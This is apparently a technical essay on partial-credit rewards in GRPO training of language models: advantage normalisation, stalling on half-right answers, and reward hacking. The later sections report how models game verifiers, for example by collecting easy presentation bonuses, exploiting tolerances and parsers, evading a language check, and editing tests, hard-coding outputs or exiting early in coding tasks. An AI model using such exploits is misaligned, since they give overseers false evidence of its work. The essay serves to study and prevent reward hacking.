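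A designer could replace the reward model's score with a measure of numerical closeness. Rescaling by $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ would then be a mistake, because it always gives the best wrong answer $+\alpha$ and the worst $-\alpha$, even if those answers are 5,000 and 5,100 and the truth is 100. A fixed formula such as $1/(1+e)$, where $e$ is the error, has a known range, so multiplying it by a small weight is enough to keep wrong answers scoring below correct ones. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation still magnifies such tiny differences, unless the designer rounds the scores so that answers far from the truth tie.

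### Fading partial credit out

The simplest schedule depends on time. Sahoo keeps the continuous reward at full weight until step $T_s$, then moves linearly to the binary reward by step $T_e$:

$$R(t) = \lambda(t)\,R_{\text{binary}} + \big(1-\lambda(t)\big)\,R_{\text{cont}}, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t - T_s}{T_e - T_s} \quad \text{for } T_s \le t \le T_e.$$

After $T_e$, the policy receives only the binary reward. This schedule's weakness is that the designer has to guess its timing. If the partial credit disappears before the policy produces any correct answers, every group has zero advantage and learning stops.

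Fading by success rate avoids the guess. If $\hat p$ is the policy's recent success rate, the weight could be

$$w = w_0 \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\hat p}{0.2}\right),$$

which starts at $w_0$ and reaches zero when the policy is right 20% of the time. At that rate, about 83% of groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers, so the binary reward can take over. Because prompts differ in difficulty, the designer should track $\hat p$ for each prompt or each class of similar prompts.

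An even simpler version gives partial credit only in groups with no correct answer. These groups become rarer as the success rate rises, so partial credit phases out automatically.

Both versions have a risk that the timed schedule lacks. If the partial credit makes the policy cautious, the success rate may never rise, and then the credit never fades. A deadline solves this, provided the policy still occasionally answers correctly at that point. There seem to be no published experiments on fading by success rate for language models, so these rules are based on arithmetic.

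Sahoo tested timed fading in a small experiment. He trained Qwen3-4B on the GSM8K word problems for 200 steps, with four answers per problem. The two schedules, one in each direction, ran from step 50 to step 150. The test set had 100 problems.

| Reward | Accuracy | "Stability" |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, plus a small format bonus | 40% | 0.862 |
| Continuous | 28% | 0.911 |
| Continuous, then binary | 33% | 0.755 |
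| Binary, then continuous | 33% | 0.904 |

The table doesn't support the abstract's claim that the hybrids improved convergence speed and stability over both alternatives. One hybrid was the least stable of the four rewards, and neither hybrid was more stable than the continuous reward. All four runs reached their highest accuracy by step 4 or 5, which probably reflects a lucky small batch. The stability measure is $1/(1+\text{Var}(R))$, where $\text{Var}(R)$ is the variance of the rewards, so a reward that gave every answer 0.5 would get a perfect score.

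The accuracy figures are weak evidence as well. They come from one training run per reward, and with 100 test problems, chance could produce a gap of about 13 points between two equally good models. The binary reward scored 12 points higher than the continuous reward and 7 points higher than the hybrids. Sahoo gives no score for the model before training, so it isn't clear that any of the rewards helped.

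Even a larger version of this experiment would provide little evidence about numerical partial credit by itself, because the continuous reward also included fluency, length and style. Sahoo observed that the easier components, such as fluency, rose quickly while correctness lagged. The task was also a poor candidate for partial credit. If the model had a 40% chance of solving each problem, 84% of groups of four answers would contain both right and wrong ones, so the binary reward would already provide plenty of training signal.

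## Why training can settle on half-right answers

A policy can get stuck on half-right answers even when the verifier has no loophole to exploit. One possible cause is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can make a tiny difference in reward between wrong answers count as much as a correct answer. Another is that policy gradients strengthen common answers much faster than rare ones.

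### A near miss with the force of a right answer

Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, and one earns 0.05 for being close while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.00625 and the standard deviation is about 0.0165. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the close answer gets an advantage of about +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer gets under a binary reward. If GRPO only subtracted the mean, the close answer would get 0.044 and the correct answer 0.875, which preserves the 1-to-20 ratio between their rewards.

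The difference matters most when correct answers are rare. At a success rate of 1%, there are about 12 all-wrong groups of eight for every group with a correct answer. If each all-wrong group contains one near miss with a reward of 0.05, then with the division, near misses dominate about 12 updates for every one that a correct answer dominates, and all these updates are equally strong. Without the division, each near miss has only a twentieth of the influence of a correct answer, so correct answers have more influence in total.

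GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, so the resulting advantages don't reflect how widely the rewards were spread. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of two groups, one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Both get advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. In that paper's experiment, dropping the division made the reward rise faster and peak higher, though a higher reward doesn't necessarily mean better answers. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards.

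It also magnifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum error in the estimated update is inversely proportional to the variance of a prompt's rewards. The near-miss group above has 1/400 of the variance of a group with one correct answer, so a prompt that typically produced near-miss groups like this would have a minimum error 400 times as high, other things being equal.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports a matching experimental result. Removing the division improved the quality and variety of the trained model's writing when the rewards were dense, noisy and from a learned model, but made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free.

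Even a fixed formula based on relative error has this kind of noise, because its score depends partly on which digit a slip happens to affect. The division magnifies these chance differences along with the meaningful ones.

### Constants and ranks

The simplest remedy is to divide by a constant instead. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, drops the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies that division as the step that alters the training objective. DAPO discards groups whose rewards are all equal, but this doesn't help here because a group with one near miss has unequal rewards.

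Without the division, if partial credit has a small weight, all-wrong groups hardly change the policy, which brings back much of the sparsity that partial credit is meant to fix. Dropping the division also removes the correction that can stop relative error from favouring low guesses. One compromise is to keep the division but increase the small constant that software adds to the standard deviation. With a constant of 0.1, the near miss above gets +0.38 and a lone correct answer gets +2.03.

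Ranks take the opposite approach and ignore the size of the differences altogether. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, tested two rewards based on an answer's rank $r$ within its group, where 1 is the best rank and $r_{\max}$ the worst:

$$R_{\text{pure}} = \frac{r_{\max}-r}{r_{\max}-1}, \qquad R_{\text{hybrid}} = R_{\text{binary}} + 0.1\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{r_{\max}}{r}-1\right).$$

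Under the pure version of ranking, eight answers with no ties always earn evenly spaced rewards from 1 down to 0. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the best answer gets +1.53 and the worst gets −1.53, whether the errors are all below 1% or all above 1,000%. Ranking therefore limits the effect of an outlier, such as a delay prediction that is 3,000 minutes off. But it also exaggerates trivial differences, even in an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

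The hybrid version keeps every correct answer's reward above every wrong one's. Niu and colleagues also clip the advantages, so that a wrong answer's is never above +0.001 and a correct answer's is never below −0.001. When every answer in a group is wrong, the update can then make the worst answers less likely but can hardly make the best ones more likely. The clipping guards directly against settling on near misses, but it also removes most of the reinforcement for promising wrong answers.

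On eight mathematics benchmarks, the hybrid method averaged 55.4% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 53.4% for plain GRPO. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the averages were 65.9% and 62.9%. Dr. GRPO scored within 0.3 points of GRPO in both cases, which fits the finding that the division matters little for binary rewards.

The hybrid's gains may not come from ranking alone, because its ranks came from a learned model and also favoured shorter correct answers. In a cleaner comparison on writing tasks, converting the scores of two existing reward models into ranks raised results from 72.9 to 73.6 for one model and from 73.1 to 74.7 for the other. Niu and colleagues didn't test ranks based on numerical error.

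### Whether random variation is enough

Partial credit adds both information and variation to the rewards in a group. An experiment can separate the two by adding variation that contains no information. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in *ReDit* by adding a small random number, zero on average, to every reward before GRPO computed the advantages. In an all-wrong group, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards then turns the noise into full-sized advantages unrelated to the quality of the answers.

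The reported benefits are surprisingly large. With noise of standard deviation 0.03, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 52.6% on the competition problems of MATH and from 89.1% to 90.8% on GSM8K. Training with noise for 1,000 steps beat training without it for 9,000. Too much noise hurt performance, and noise had no discernible effect when a learned model already supplied continuous rewards. If these results hold, they suggest that some of the benefit of partial credit could come from variation in the rewards alone.

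Their explanation for the gains is doubtful, however. They prove that the noise leaves the average update unchanged, so it can't teach the policy which wrong answers are better. They argue that noise speeds up learning by raising the variance of the rewards, citing a theorem that links low variance to slow training. But if the average update is the same, training with exact gradients would follow the same path with or without noise, so the extra variance couldn't make it faster.

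The results with Dr. GRPO also make magnified noise an unlikely cause. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so noise of about 0.03 stays small next to the 0.875 that a lone correct answer gets. Yet accuracy on GSM8K rose by 1.6 points, about as much as with GRPO.

The main results are single figures, with no report of how much they vary across seeds, and the GSM8K reward already included points for formatting and for giving a whole number. The MATH result comes from a Qwen model, and earlier research had found that Qwen models can improve even with random rewards. However, the researchers also report gains on GSM8K with Llama and Mistral models.

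In Li and colleagues' pass-rate experiments, most groups with unequal rewards had at least three different values, yet the policy gained nothing lasting over binary training. This suggests that variation in rewards is not enough on its own. A good way to test this for a particular reward would be to shuffle the partial-credit scores at random among the wrong answers in each group, which would keep the variation but remove the information about which wrong answers are better.

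### Common answers grow fastest

The second cause of half-right policies doesn't depend on the standard deviation at all. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a policy that assigns each answer a logit, a number that training can raise or lower. The answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. If the answers are unrelated to one another, the logit of answer $y$ changes at the rate

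$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)\,A(y),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability and $A(y)$ is its reward minus the policy's average reward. An answer that is ten times as common therefore grows ten times as fast for the same advantage.

Take three answers with an average reward of −0.458:

| Answer | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Growth of logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.001 | +1.458 | +0.0015 |
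| Mediocre | 0.8 | 0.3 | +1.258 | +0.3774 |
| Bad | −1 | 0.699 | −0.542 | −0.3789 |

The best answer has the largest advantage, but the mediocre answer's logit grows about 260 times as fast. If training follows this rule exactly, the best answer's probability rises slightly, to 0.11%, while the bad answer becomes less likely. The best answer's probability then falls to about 0.02% by the time the mediocre answer reaches 99%. The best answer does eventually dominate, but this takes thousands of times longer than if the mediocre answer had also earned −1. A real policy learns from sampled answers, and at 0.02% it would produce the best one only about once in 5,000 attempts.

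Extra variation in the rewards doesn't prevent this. In the example, giving the mediocre answer 0.8 instead of −1 raises the starting variance of the rewards from 0.004 to 0.68. Shang and colleagues explain that training stalls because the variance collapses later, once the policy gives the mediocre answer almost every time. A designer who checked only how many groups had unequal rewards at the start would prefer the reward that makes training stall.

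In principle, giving partial credit a small weight helps. On a scale from 0 to 1, the three rewards above are 1, 0.9 and 0. Cutting the mediocre answer's reward from 0.9 to 0.1 reduces the ratio of growth rates from about 260 to 21, and cutting it to 0.01 reduces the ratio to about 2.

But these figures compare each answer with the policy's overall average, whereas GRPO compares it with a small group. In the example, 99.2% of groups of eight don't contain the best answer, and within those groups the division cancels the small weight. When success is this rare, a small weight gives full protection only if the designer also drops or limits the division.

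### What the theorem proves

Shang and colleagues' theorem compares two training runs from the same starting policy. In the first, the mediocre answer earns its true reward, which is above the policy's starting average but below the reward for the best answer. In the second, it earns the lowest reward. Let $t_\star$ and $t_\star^{\text{no-med}}$ be the times that the two runs need to bring the policy's average true reward close to the maximum. ("Close" means that a policy which always gives the mediocre answer wouldn't qualify.) For any time $T$, however long, if the best answer's starting probability $\pi_0$ is small enough, then

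$$t_\star - t_\star^{\text{no-med}} \ge T.$$

The first time is at least on the order of $\pi_0^{-14/13}$, and the second is at most on the order of $\pi_0^{-1}$. The delay can therefore be arbitrarily long, but these bounds guarantee only that the ratio of the first time to the second is at least on the order of $\pi_0^{-1/13}$, which grows slowly as $\pi_0$ shrinks. Ignoring constants, this is about 2.9 when the best answer starts with a probability of one in a million. The actual ratio can be far larger, as in the three-answer example.

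The proof relies on strong simplifying assumptions. There is one prompt with a finite list of possible answers, and the policy is a linear softmax, meaning that each answer's logit is a weighted sum of that answer's fixed features. Different answers have unrelated features, and training uses exact gradients and infinitely small steps.

The policy must also start with most of its probability on the mediocre answer. If that answer's reward is 0.8, all the bad answers together can have at most 8% of the starting probability, which leaves over 90% for the mediocre answer. The three-answer example does not meet this condition.

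Simulations suggest that the effect also occurs in cases the proof doesn't cover. Shang and colleagues used the rewards 1, 0.8 and −1 with five possible answers. They gave the mediocre answer a starting probability of 50% and the best answer 5%, 10% or 15%. The policy still stalled around the mediocre answer, and it stalled for longer when the best answer's starting probability was lower. The same thing happened when they replaced exact gradients with estimates from sampled answers.

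### When half-right answers pull right ones up

The assumption that answers are unrelated is the least realistic for language models, where strengthening one solution usually strengthens others that share its reasoning. If $\phi(y)$ is the vector of answer $y$'s features, the full rule is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \sum_z \pi(z)\,A(z)\,\langle \phi(z), \phi(y)\rangle.$$

The inner product $\langle \phi(z), \phi(y)\rangle$ measures how similar two answers are, so each answer's push also spreads to the answers that resemble it.

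Even slight similarity between the best and mediocre answers changes the three-answer example. If all the feature vectors have length 1 and the inner product of those two answers' vectors is 0.1, the best answer's logit starts growing at 0.039 instead of 0.0015. Nearly all of that growth comes from the mediocre answer. If the mediocre answer earned −1 instead of partial credit, the best answer's logit would start growing at only 0.0019, so partial credit makes its initial growth about 20 times as fast.

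The benefit can reverse later. Once the policy's average reward passes 0.8, the mediocre answer's advantage turns negative, and the similarity starts to lower the best answer's probability too. Shang and colleagues prove that the best answer still wins without the long delay under certain conditions, including that its feature vector is longer than the mediocre answer's. They saw similar behaviour in simulations with vectors of equal length.

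If the two answers are similar enough, withholding credit from the mediocre one can stop the policy from ever settling on the best one. If their inner product is negative, giving the mediocre answer credit can leave the policy permanently stuck on it, because strengthening that answer directly weakens the best one.

The earlier multiplication $17 \times 24 = 408$ shows both possibilities. A solution that reaches 418 through an error in the final addition shares nearly all its working with a correct solution, so strengthening it should make 408 more likely. A blind guess of 400 shares almost none of that working, yet it earns slightly more partial credit. Li and colleagues effectively measured this kind of similarity when they tested whether pass-rate updates made a correct program more likely, and on most problems the effect was tiny.

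### Two instructions, one learned

Shang and colleagues then tested whether a real language model can get stuck in this way. They added the same two instructions, such as to start the response with a verb, to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts. They compared a reward that gave 0.5 for each instruction followed with one that gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,000 steps, sampling 96 responses per prompt, and repeated the comparison with different pairs of instructions.

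When the model followed one instruction much more often than the other at the start, it could learn only the easier one with partial credit but both with the binary reward. When the starting rates were similar, both rewards tended to work well. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

Suppose that in a group of 96 responses, one follows both instructions, 47 follow only the easy one and 48 follow neither. Under the binary reward, the fully correct response gets +9.75 and every other response gets −0.10. Under partial credit, the fully correct response gets +2.86 and each of the 47 half-right responses gets +0.94. About 94% of the total upward push therefore goes to responses that follow only the easy instruction. This resembles the easy-test bias in code rewards, except that the fully correct response still has the highest score.

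The policy could in theory learn the easy instruction first and the hard one afterwards. Once every response follows the easy instruction, scores can differ only on the hard one, so the two rewards give the same advantages. But by then the policy may have almost stopped producing responses that follow the hard instruction, so few groups would contain any difference in score to learn from.

In the setting where it beat partial credit, however, the binary reward taught both instructions in only about half the runs and neither in the rest. The outcome varied even when the researchers fixed the random seed, because of small differences in how graphics processors carry out calculations. A designer with that task would be choosing between partial credit, which teaches one instruction, and a binary reward, which has a roughly even chance of teaching both or neither.

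The large groups also helped the binary reward. If 1% of responses follow both instructions, 62% of groups of 96 contain at least one success, compared with 8% of groups of 8. The researchers tried several pairs of instructions and reported those that showed representative behaviour, so the experiment shows that partial credit can cause this failure but not how often it does.

They also report counterexamples: for some other instruction pairs, Qwen3-1.7B started out following one instruction much more often than the other, yet partial credit quickly taught it both. The binary reward also taught both instructions in one such case but failed in another. The binary reward often failed when the model almost never followed both instructions at once at the start.

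### Which way partial credit will go

These results qualify the earlier argument that partial credit can lead a policy to its first correct answers. Its success depends on how often the policy is fully correct at the start and on whether reinforcing half-right answers also makes fully correct ones more likely.

| Fully correct answers at the start | Half-right answers lead towards right ones | Half-right answers lead elsewhere |
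|---|---|---|
| Often enough to learn from | Either reward can work | Binary reward is safer |
| Almost never | Start with partial credit | Try easier problems, hints or worked solutions |

"Often enough" depends on the group size and the training budget, so the same policy can belong in the top row with groups of 96 and in the bottom row with groups of eight. Half-right answers matter most when the policy already gives them often. Shang and colleagues prove that incorrect rewards for sufficiently improbable answers hardly affect training over a fixed period.

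A policy can also move from the bottom row to the top row during training, so they suggest studying rewards that change over time. They cite *RL Grokking Recipe*, where starting with partial credit and then switching to a binary reward worked better than using the binary reward throughout.

The earlier physics example shows why the switch matters. Once the policy uses the right formula in 90% of attempts, 4.5% of attempts are fully correct and 85.5% have the right formula but an arithmetic mistake. If we treat each kind of answer as a single, unrelated answer, and the half-right ones still earn 0.9, their logit grows about nine times as fast as the logit of the correct ones. Under a binary reward, only the logit of the correct answers grows.

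## How partial-credit rewards are gamed

Reward hacking, unlike stalling on half-right answers, requires a loophole, and partial credit creates more opportunities for loopholes. The designer has to define "partly right" precisely enough for a program to check, and training reinforces any answer that meets the definition, including answers the designer never considered.

Models can game partial-credit rewards in three main ways. They can collect a part of the reward that is easier to earn than solving the task, such as a bonus for stating units. They can give wrong answers that fall within the tolerance or that the parser accepts as correct. They can also repeat a step that earns a reward every time.

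### Cases from simulated robots and games

The standard example of gaming a reward by repeating a step comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which a learner had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to Ng and colleagues, the learner earned a reward whenever it got closer to the goal and lost nothing for moving away, so it rode in circles.

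Suppose an agent earns one point for each metre it moves closer to a goal 100 metres away. If it rides straight there, it earns 100 points, once. If it rides in a circle that takes it 20 metres closer and then 20 metres back, it earns 20 points a lap and passes 100 on the sixth lap. Subtracting a point for each metre lost would make every lap worth zero, which is how potential-based shaping prevents the problem.

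In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course, not by advancing around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to maximise that score. The researchers had assumed the score would reflect finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

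In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. Because a reward for success alone would be sparse, they also designed shaping rewards for the stages of the task. In an often-retold episode from this work, one reward depended on the height of the brick's underside, and the arm earned this easy component by flipping the brick over instead of lifting it.

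A language model that gets one score for a finished answer has fewer chances to gain reward by repeating a step than the bicycle or the boat. It can still gain by repeating items within the answer if the reward formula counts them. Shen and colleagues addressed one such case by lowering the score when a model draws more boxes than there are objects in the picture. For answers scored once, easy components and loose checks are usually a bigger danger than repetition.

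### Credit for looking like physics

The most direct test of easy components comes from Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, who trained a model on physics problems with two rewards. The binary reward was 1 for a correct answer. The dense reward added four terms to correctness:

| Term | Reward | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | +1 | The answer is the right option, a number within 1% of the true value, or an equivalent formula |
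| Format | +0.10 | The final-answer box contains something |
| Units | +0.15 | The solution states at least one unit, and the software recognises every unit it finds |
| Symbols | +0.20 | The software can parse the top and bottom of at least one fraction |
| Conservation | −0.25 | The answer violates an energy or momentum balance by more than 5% |

Yang clips the total to the range from −1 to 1. A wrong answer can earn at most 0.45, and a correct one earns at least 0.85, even with the conservation penalty. The reward therefore passes the earlier test that every wrong answer must score below every correct one.

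None of the positive extra terms depends on whether the answer is correct, so a solution that mentions 5 kg, writes one half as a fraction and puts any number in the box can collect the full 0.45. The conservation term does depend on the physics, but it can only lower the reward, and it applies only to problems with the necessary annotation.

The model was Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which reads diagrams as well as text. Yang trained it on 2,268 problems with 16 answers per problem, and compared the two rewards after 60 steps from the same random seed. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on four open-ended benchmarks:

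| Benchmark | Untrained | Binary | Dense | Binary minus dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 23.9% | 32.2% | 23.3% | +8.9 |
| OlympiadBench-Physics | 39.3% | 45.4% | 40.5% | +4.9 |
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0% | 25.6% | 19.2% | +6.4 |
| PhysUniBench, open-ended | 35.3% | 37.0% | 37.7% | −0.7 |

On PhysReason, training with the dense reward made the model slightly worse. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the dense reward did better, but by at most 0.6 points.

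### What the extra terms teach

Yang illustrates the problem with eight answers to a question whose true answer is 19.6 newtons. Four are right and four are wrong. (The dense advantages below follow from the rewards Yang lists and differ slightly from the ones in the paper.)

| Final answer | Features of the solution | Binary advantage | Dense reward | Dense advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6, four times | Varied | +1 | 1.00 | +0.96 |
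| 42.0 | Units and a fraction | −1 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 42.0 | A fraction, no units | −1 | 0.30 | −0.83 |
| 19.8 | Units, no fraction | −1 | 0.25 | −0.96 |
| None | Rambling | −1 | 0 | −1.59 |

The answer 19.8 is just outside the 1% tolerance and probably came from an arithmetic slip, yet it earns less than either answer of 42.0. A reward that decays exponentially with relative error, with a scale of 10%, would have given 19.8 about 0.90 and 42.0 almost nothing.

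The ranking does more damage when no answer is right. If the group contained only the four wrong answers, the 42.0 with units and a fraction would get an advantage of +1.23, and 19.8 would get 0. The update would strengthen a solution because of how it looks, even though its answer is off by more than a factor of two.

According to Yang, the extra terms matter only when they reorder answers within a group. They changed the order of 14.3% of pairs, and 87% of those changes were between wrong answers, where the terms reward presentation rather than physics.

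The count supports part of this explanation, but the premise is too strong. Changing the spacing between rewards can alter the update even when their order stays the same.

Yang also argues that the binary reward gives advantages the greatest possible variance. But any reward that varies within a group has that variance after the division, so this doesn't distinguish binary rewards from partial credit. A better argument for the binary reward is that differences among wrong answers reduce the contrast between wrong and right ones. By Yang's approximation, this lowers a correct answer's advantage by about 3% when half the group is right and by 12% when one answer in 16 is. That seems too small to explain gaps of five to nine points, so the updates that reward presentation are the more likely cause.

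If so, the harm should fade once the exploit is complete and every solution includes a box, a recognised unit and a fraction. Wrong answers would then all earn 0.45 and right ones 1, apart from any conservation penalties, so the advantages would be the same as under the binary reward. A 60-step run may end before that happens. Counting units and fractions in wrong answers throughout training would test this.

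### How far the physics result reaches

Yang trained the dense version with only one seed. Two more binary runs scored about 43% on PhysReason, 11 points above the run in the table, so chance alone can produce differences larger than the table's 8.9-point gap on that benchmark. The gaps on the two olympiad benchmarks are more convincing because the three binary runs scored similarly, averaging 46.2% on OlympiadBench-Physics and 26.3% on PhysOlym-A, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.7 points.

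The PhysReason result also depends on the grader. When Yang had a second language model, Qwen3-32B, regrade the same answers, the dense version scored 53.5% and the binary one 51.9%. Yang suggests that the dense reward taught the model to write well-formed near misses, which a lenient grader accepts. But the second grader also raised the untrained model's score by 25 points and a larger untrained model's by 37, compared with 30 for the dense version, so an increase of that size doesn't show that a model was trained on partial credit. Yang regraded the dense version's answers on PhysReason and PhysUniBench but not on the two olympiad benchmarks.

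The set-up also favoured the binary reward. Before training, Yang removed the problems that the model always or never solved, about 22% of the total. Designers turn to partial credit because of the problems that a model never solves.

The training also used DAPO's rule of discarding groups whose rewards are all equal. With the binary reward, this removes every group in which all the answers are wrong. With the dense reward, all-wrong groups usually have unequal rewards, so if the rule was applied to the full dense reward, they stayed in the batch and trained the model on presentation. The two versions would then have taken the same number of steps, but with different amounts of useful signal per step.

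Yang left testing each term separately to later work, so one term could have caused most of the damage. The fraction term is a plausible candidate because it has the largest positive weight and the weakest connection to physics. The experiment is good evidence against rewarding the features of a physics solution, but it provides little evidence for or against rewarding numerical closeness, which the dense reward didn't measure.

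### When close answers count as correct

A tolerance is a crude form of partial credit because it gives full marks to answers that are only approximately right. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of too wide a tolerance by training models to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an exact verifier, training raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%.

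They then replaced the exact verifier with one that also accepted wrong answers whose relative error was below a threshold of either 0.1 or 1. The true answer to the example is 79.637, so any answer between about 71.7 and 87.6 passes with a threshold of 0.1, and any answer between 0 and about 159.3 passes with a threshold of 1. The larger threshold is nearly as lenient as the rewards that give credit for always answering 0.

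Accuracy rose and then levelled off below the level reached with the exact verifier. By about step 50, almost every wrong answer was close enough for the loose verifier to accept. These answers earned the same reward as exact ones, so almost every group had zero advantage. For example, if each answer passes 99% of the time, 96% of groups of four have identical rewards.

All the rewards in this study were 0 or 1, so the exploit doesn't depend on a graded score. Grading inside the tolerance could weaken it. If four answers are off by 0%, 2%, 5% and 8%, a binary reward with a 10% tolerance gives all four a 1, and the policy learns nothing from them. A reward that falls linearly from 1 for an exact answer to 0 at 10% error gives them advantages of +1.24, +0.58, −0.41 and −1.40, so training still favors the more accurate answers. This fits Fang and colleagues' transit study, where a graded reward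 beat a binary one with the same 30-minute cut-off.

### A smaller error rate with worse results

Egashira and colleagues then cut the accepted band in half, keeping only the part above the true value or only the part below. This one-sided verifier accepts fewer wrong answers than the symmetric one, but the models trained with it did worse, especially the 7-billion-parameter OLMo3.

The researchers suggest that a one-sided band, which accepts errors in only one direction, pushes the model towards overestimates or underestimates. The earlier result about tolerances explains why. If the true value is 100 and the verifier accepts answers from 90 to 110, a model that makes small errors does best by aiming at 100. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, a model that aims at 100 fails whenever it errs low, while one that aims at 105 can err by 5 in either direction, so the reward favours aiming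 at a wrong answer.

One-sided bands can arise by accident. If the true value is 100, a verifier that drops the decimals before comparing two numbers accepts everything from 100 to 100.99 but rejects 99.99.

Egashira and colleagues also tested verifiers that accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly kept reasoning correctly and put the word at the start, and accuracy levelled off. When it was "python", the models wrote something that looked like a Python program and then made up its output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

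To explain the difference, the researchers average the true advantage over the answers that contain a pattern $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of answers with the pattern and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that an exact verifier would give answer $y$. In a group with four right answers and four wrong ones, the advantages are +1 and −1. If the pattern appears in all four right answers and one wrong one, $C(t)$ is +0.6. If it appears in one right answer and all four wrong ones, $C(t)$ is −0.6.

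Common patterns with a negative $C(t)$ led to collapse, while common patterns with a positive $C(t)$ usually led to a plateau. Rare patterns with a negative $C(t)$ tended to disappear before they did harm. The same calculation works for a component of a partial-credit reward. For example, a bonus for stating units is much safer if answers that state units are right more often than answers that don't.

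Checking some answers exactly can also limit the damage. In runs that would otherwise have levelled off, using the exact verifier on only one step in ten mostly restored normal learning. The models often kept the rewarded pattern but combined it with correct work. The loose verifier then accepted every answer, so the models learned almost entirely from the steps that used the exact verifier. Runs that would otherwise have collapsed needed the exact verifier on every second step.

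### Tolerances and parsers in working verifiers

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, but widely used verifiers have similar ones. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four of these verifiers on altered versions of 4,990 reference answers. The verifiers should have accepted the alterations that kept the meaning and rejected those that changed it.

One of the four verifiers compares numbers with a relative tolerance of $10^{-4}$, or 0.01%. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the true value was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the true value was 10,000 or more. Overall, it accepted 16% of the off-by-one answers, an average that hides the sharp boundary at 10,000. The other three verifiers rejected every off-by-one answer.

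With a relative tolerance $\tau$, a verifier accepts an answer that is off by $k$ whenever the true value is at least $k/\tau$ in magnitude. At $\tau = 10^{-4}$, it accepts off-by-one answers once the true value reaches 10,000. At the 1% tolerance common for physics problems, the threshold is only 100. An off-by-one error is harmless for a measured length but serious for a counting problem, where 12,346 is wrong if the answer is 12,345.

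Even a smooth reward curve based on relative error can give a wrong answer almost full credit. If the reward decays exponentially with a scale of 10% relative error, an answer of 10,001 earns 0.999 when the true value is 10,000. In a group that also contains a very bad answer, the exact answer and the near miss get almost identical advantages. Whole-number answers therefore need an exact check, whatever curve the designer uses for partial credit.

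Xin ran no training, so the audit doesn't show how often a policy would learn to exploit the boundary. A policy gains nothing by changing 12,345 to 12,346 if it can already produce the right answer. The more likely harm is that, on every problem with a large enough answer, training reinforces a faulty method, such as counting both ends of a range instead of only one.

Parsers more often make the opposite mistake and reject correct answers. The four verifiers accepted between 54% and 95% of answers whose meaning hadn't changed. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one verifier's failures. For example, a full stop after a correct formula could make it count as wrong. Egashira and colleagues found that consistent errors of this kind usually only delay training, because the policy learns to avoid the format that fails.

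However, a model can also exploit a reward by avoiding a format. When the researchers rejected every answer in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo3 kept using English but added repetitive words that made the language-detection software misclassify the text.

Models can also exploit how parsers handle answers with several parts. When grading PhysReason, Yang's judge checks whether any of the model's boxed answers matches the reference. That is reasonable for a test, but a model trained with this judge could box five guesses. Yang's training reward reads only the last box.

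### Binary rewards have exploits too

A binary reward gives no partial credit for presentation, but it still rewards a model that passes the verifier by cheating. For models that fix bugs in software projects, *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists changing or deleting the tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and exiting early with a success code. A model can also look for the official fix, which sometimes remains in the project's stored history. Each of these methods can earn the full reward, even when the reward depends on hidden tests.

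Such cheating can be common. *Countdown-Code* (2026) examined programs that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a set of short coding problems. After reinforcement learning, up to 41% of one model's passing programs were cheats. A pass-or-fail reward based on those tests would have given each of these cheats full reward.

Partial credit makes this worse when a policy can cheat piece by piece. Suppose a policy tries to hard-code the expected outputs of ten tests and gets each one right 30% of the time, independently. It passes all ten in about six attempts per million, so a binary reward would almost never reinforce the cheating. A reward equal to the fraction of tests passed would average 0.3 and rise with every extra output the policy gets right. Partial credit can therefore lead a policy to its first complete cheat, just as it can lead one to its first correct answer.

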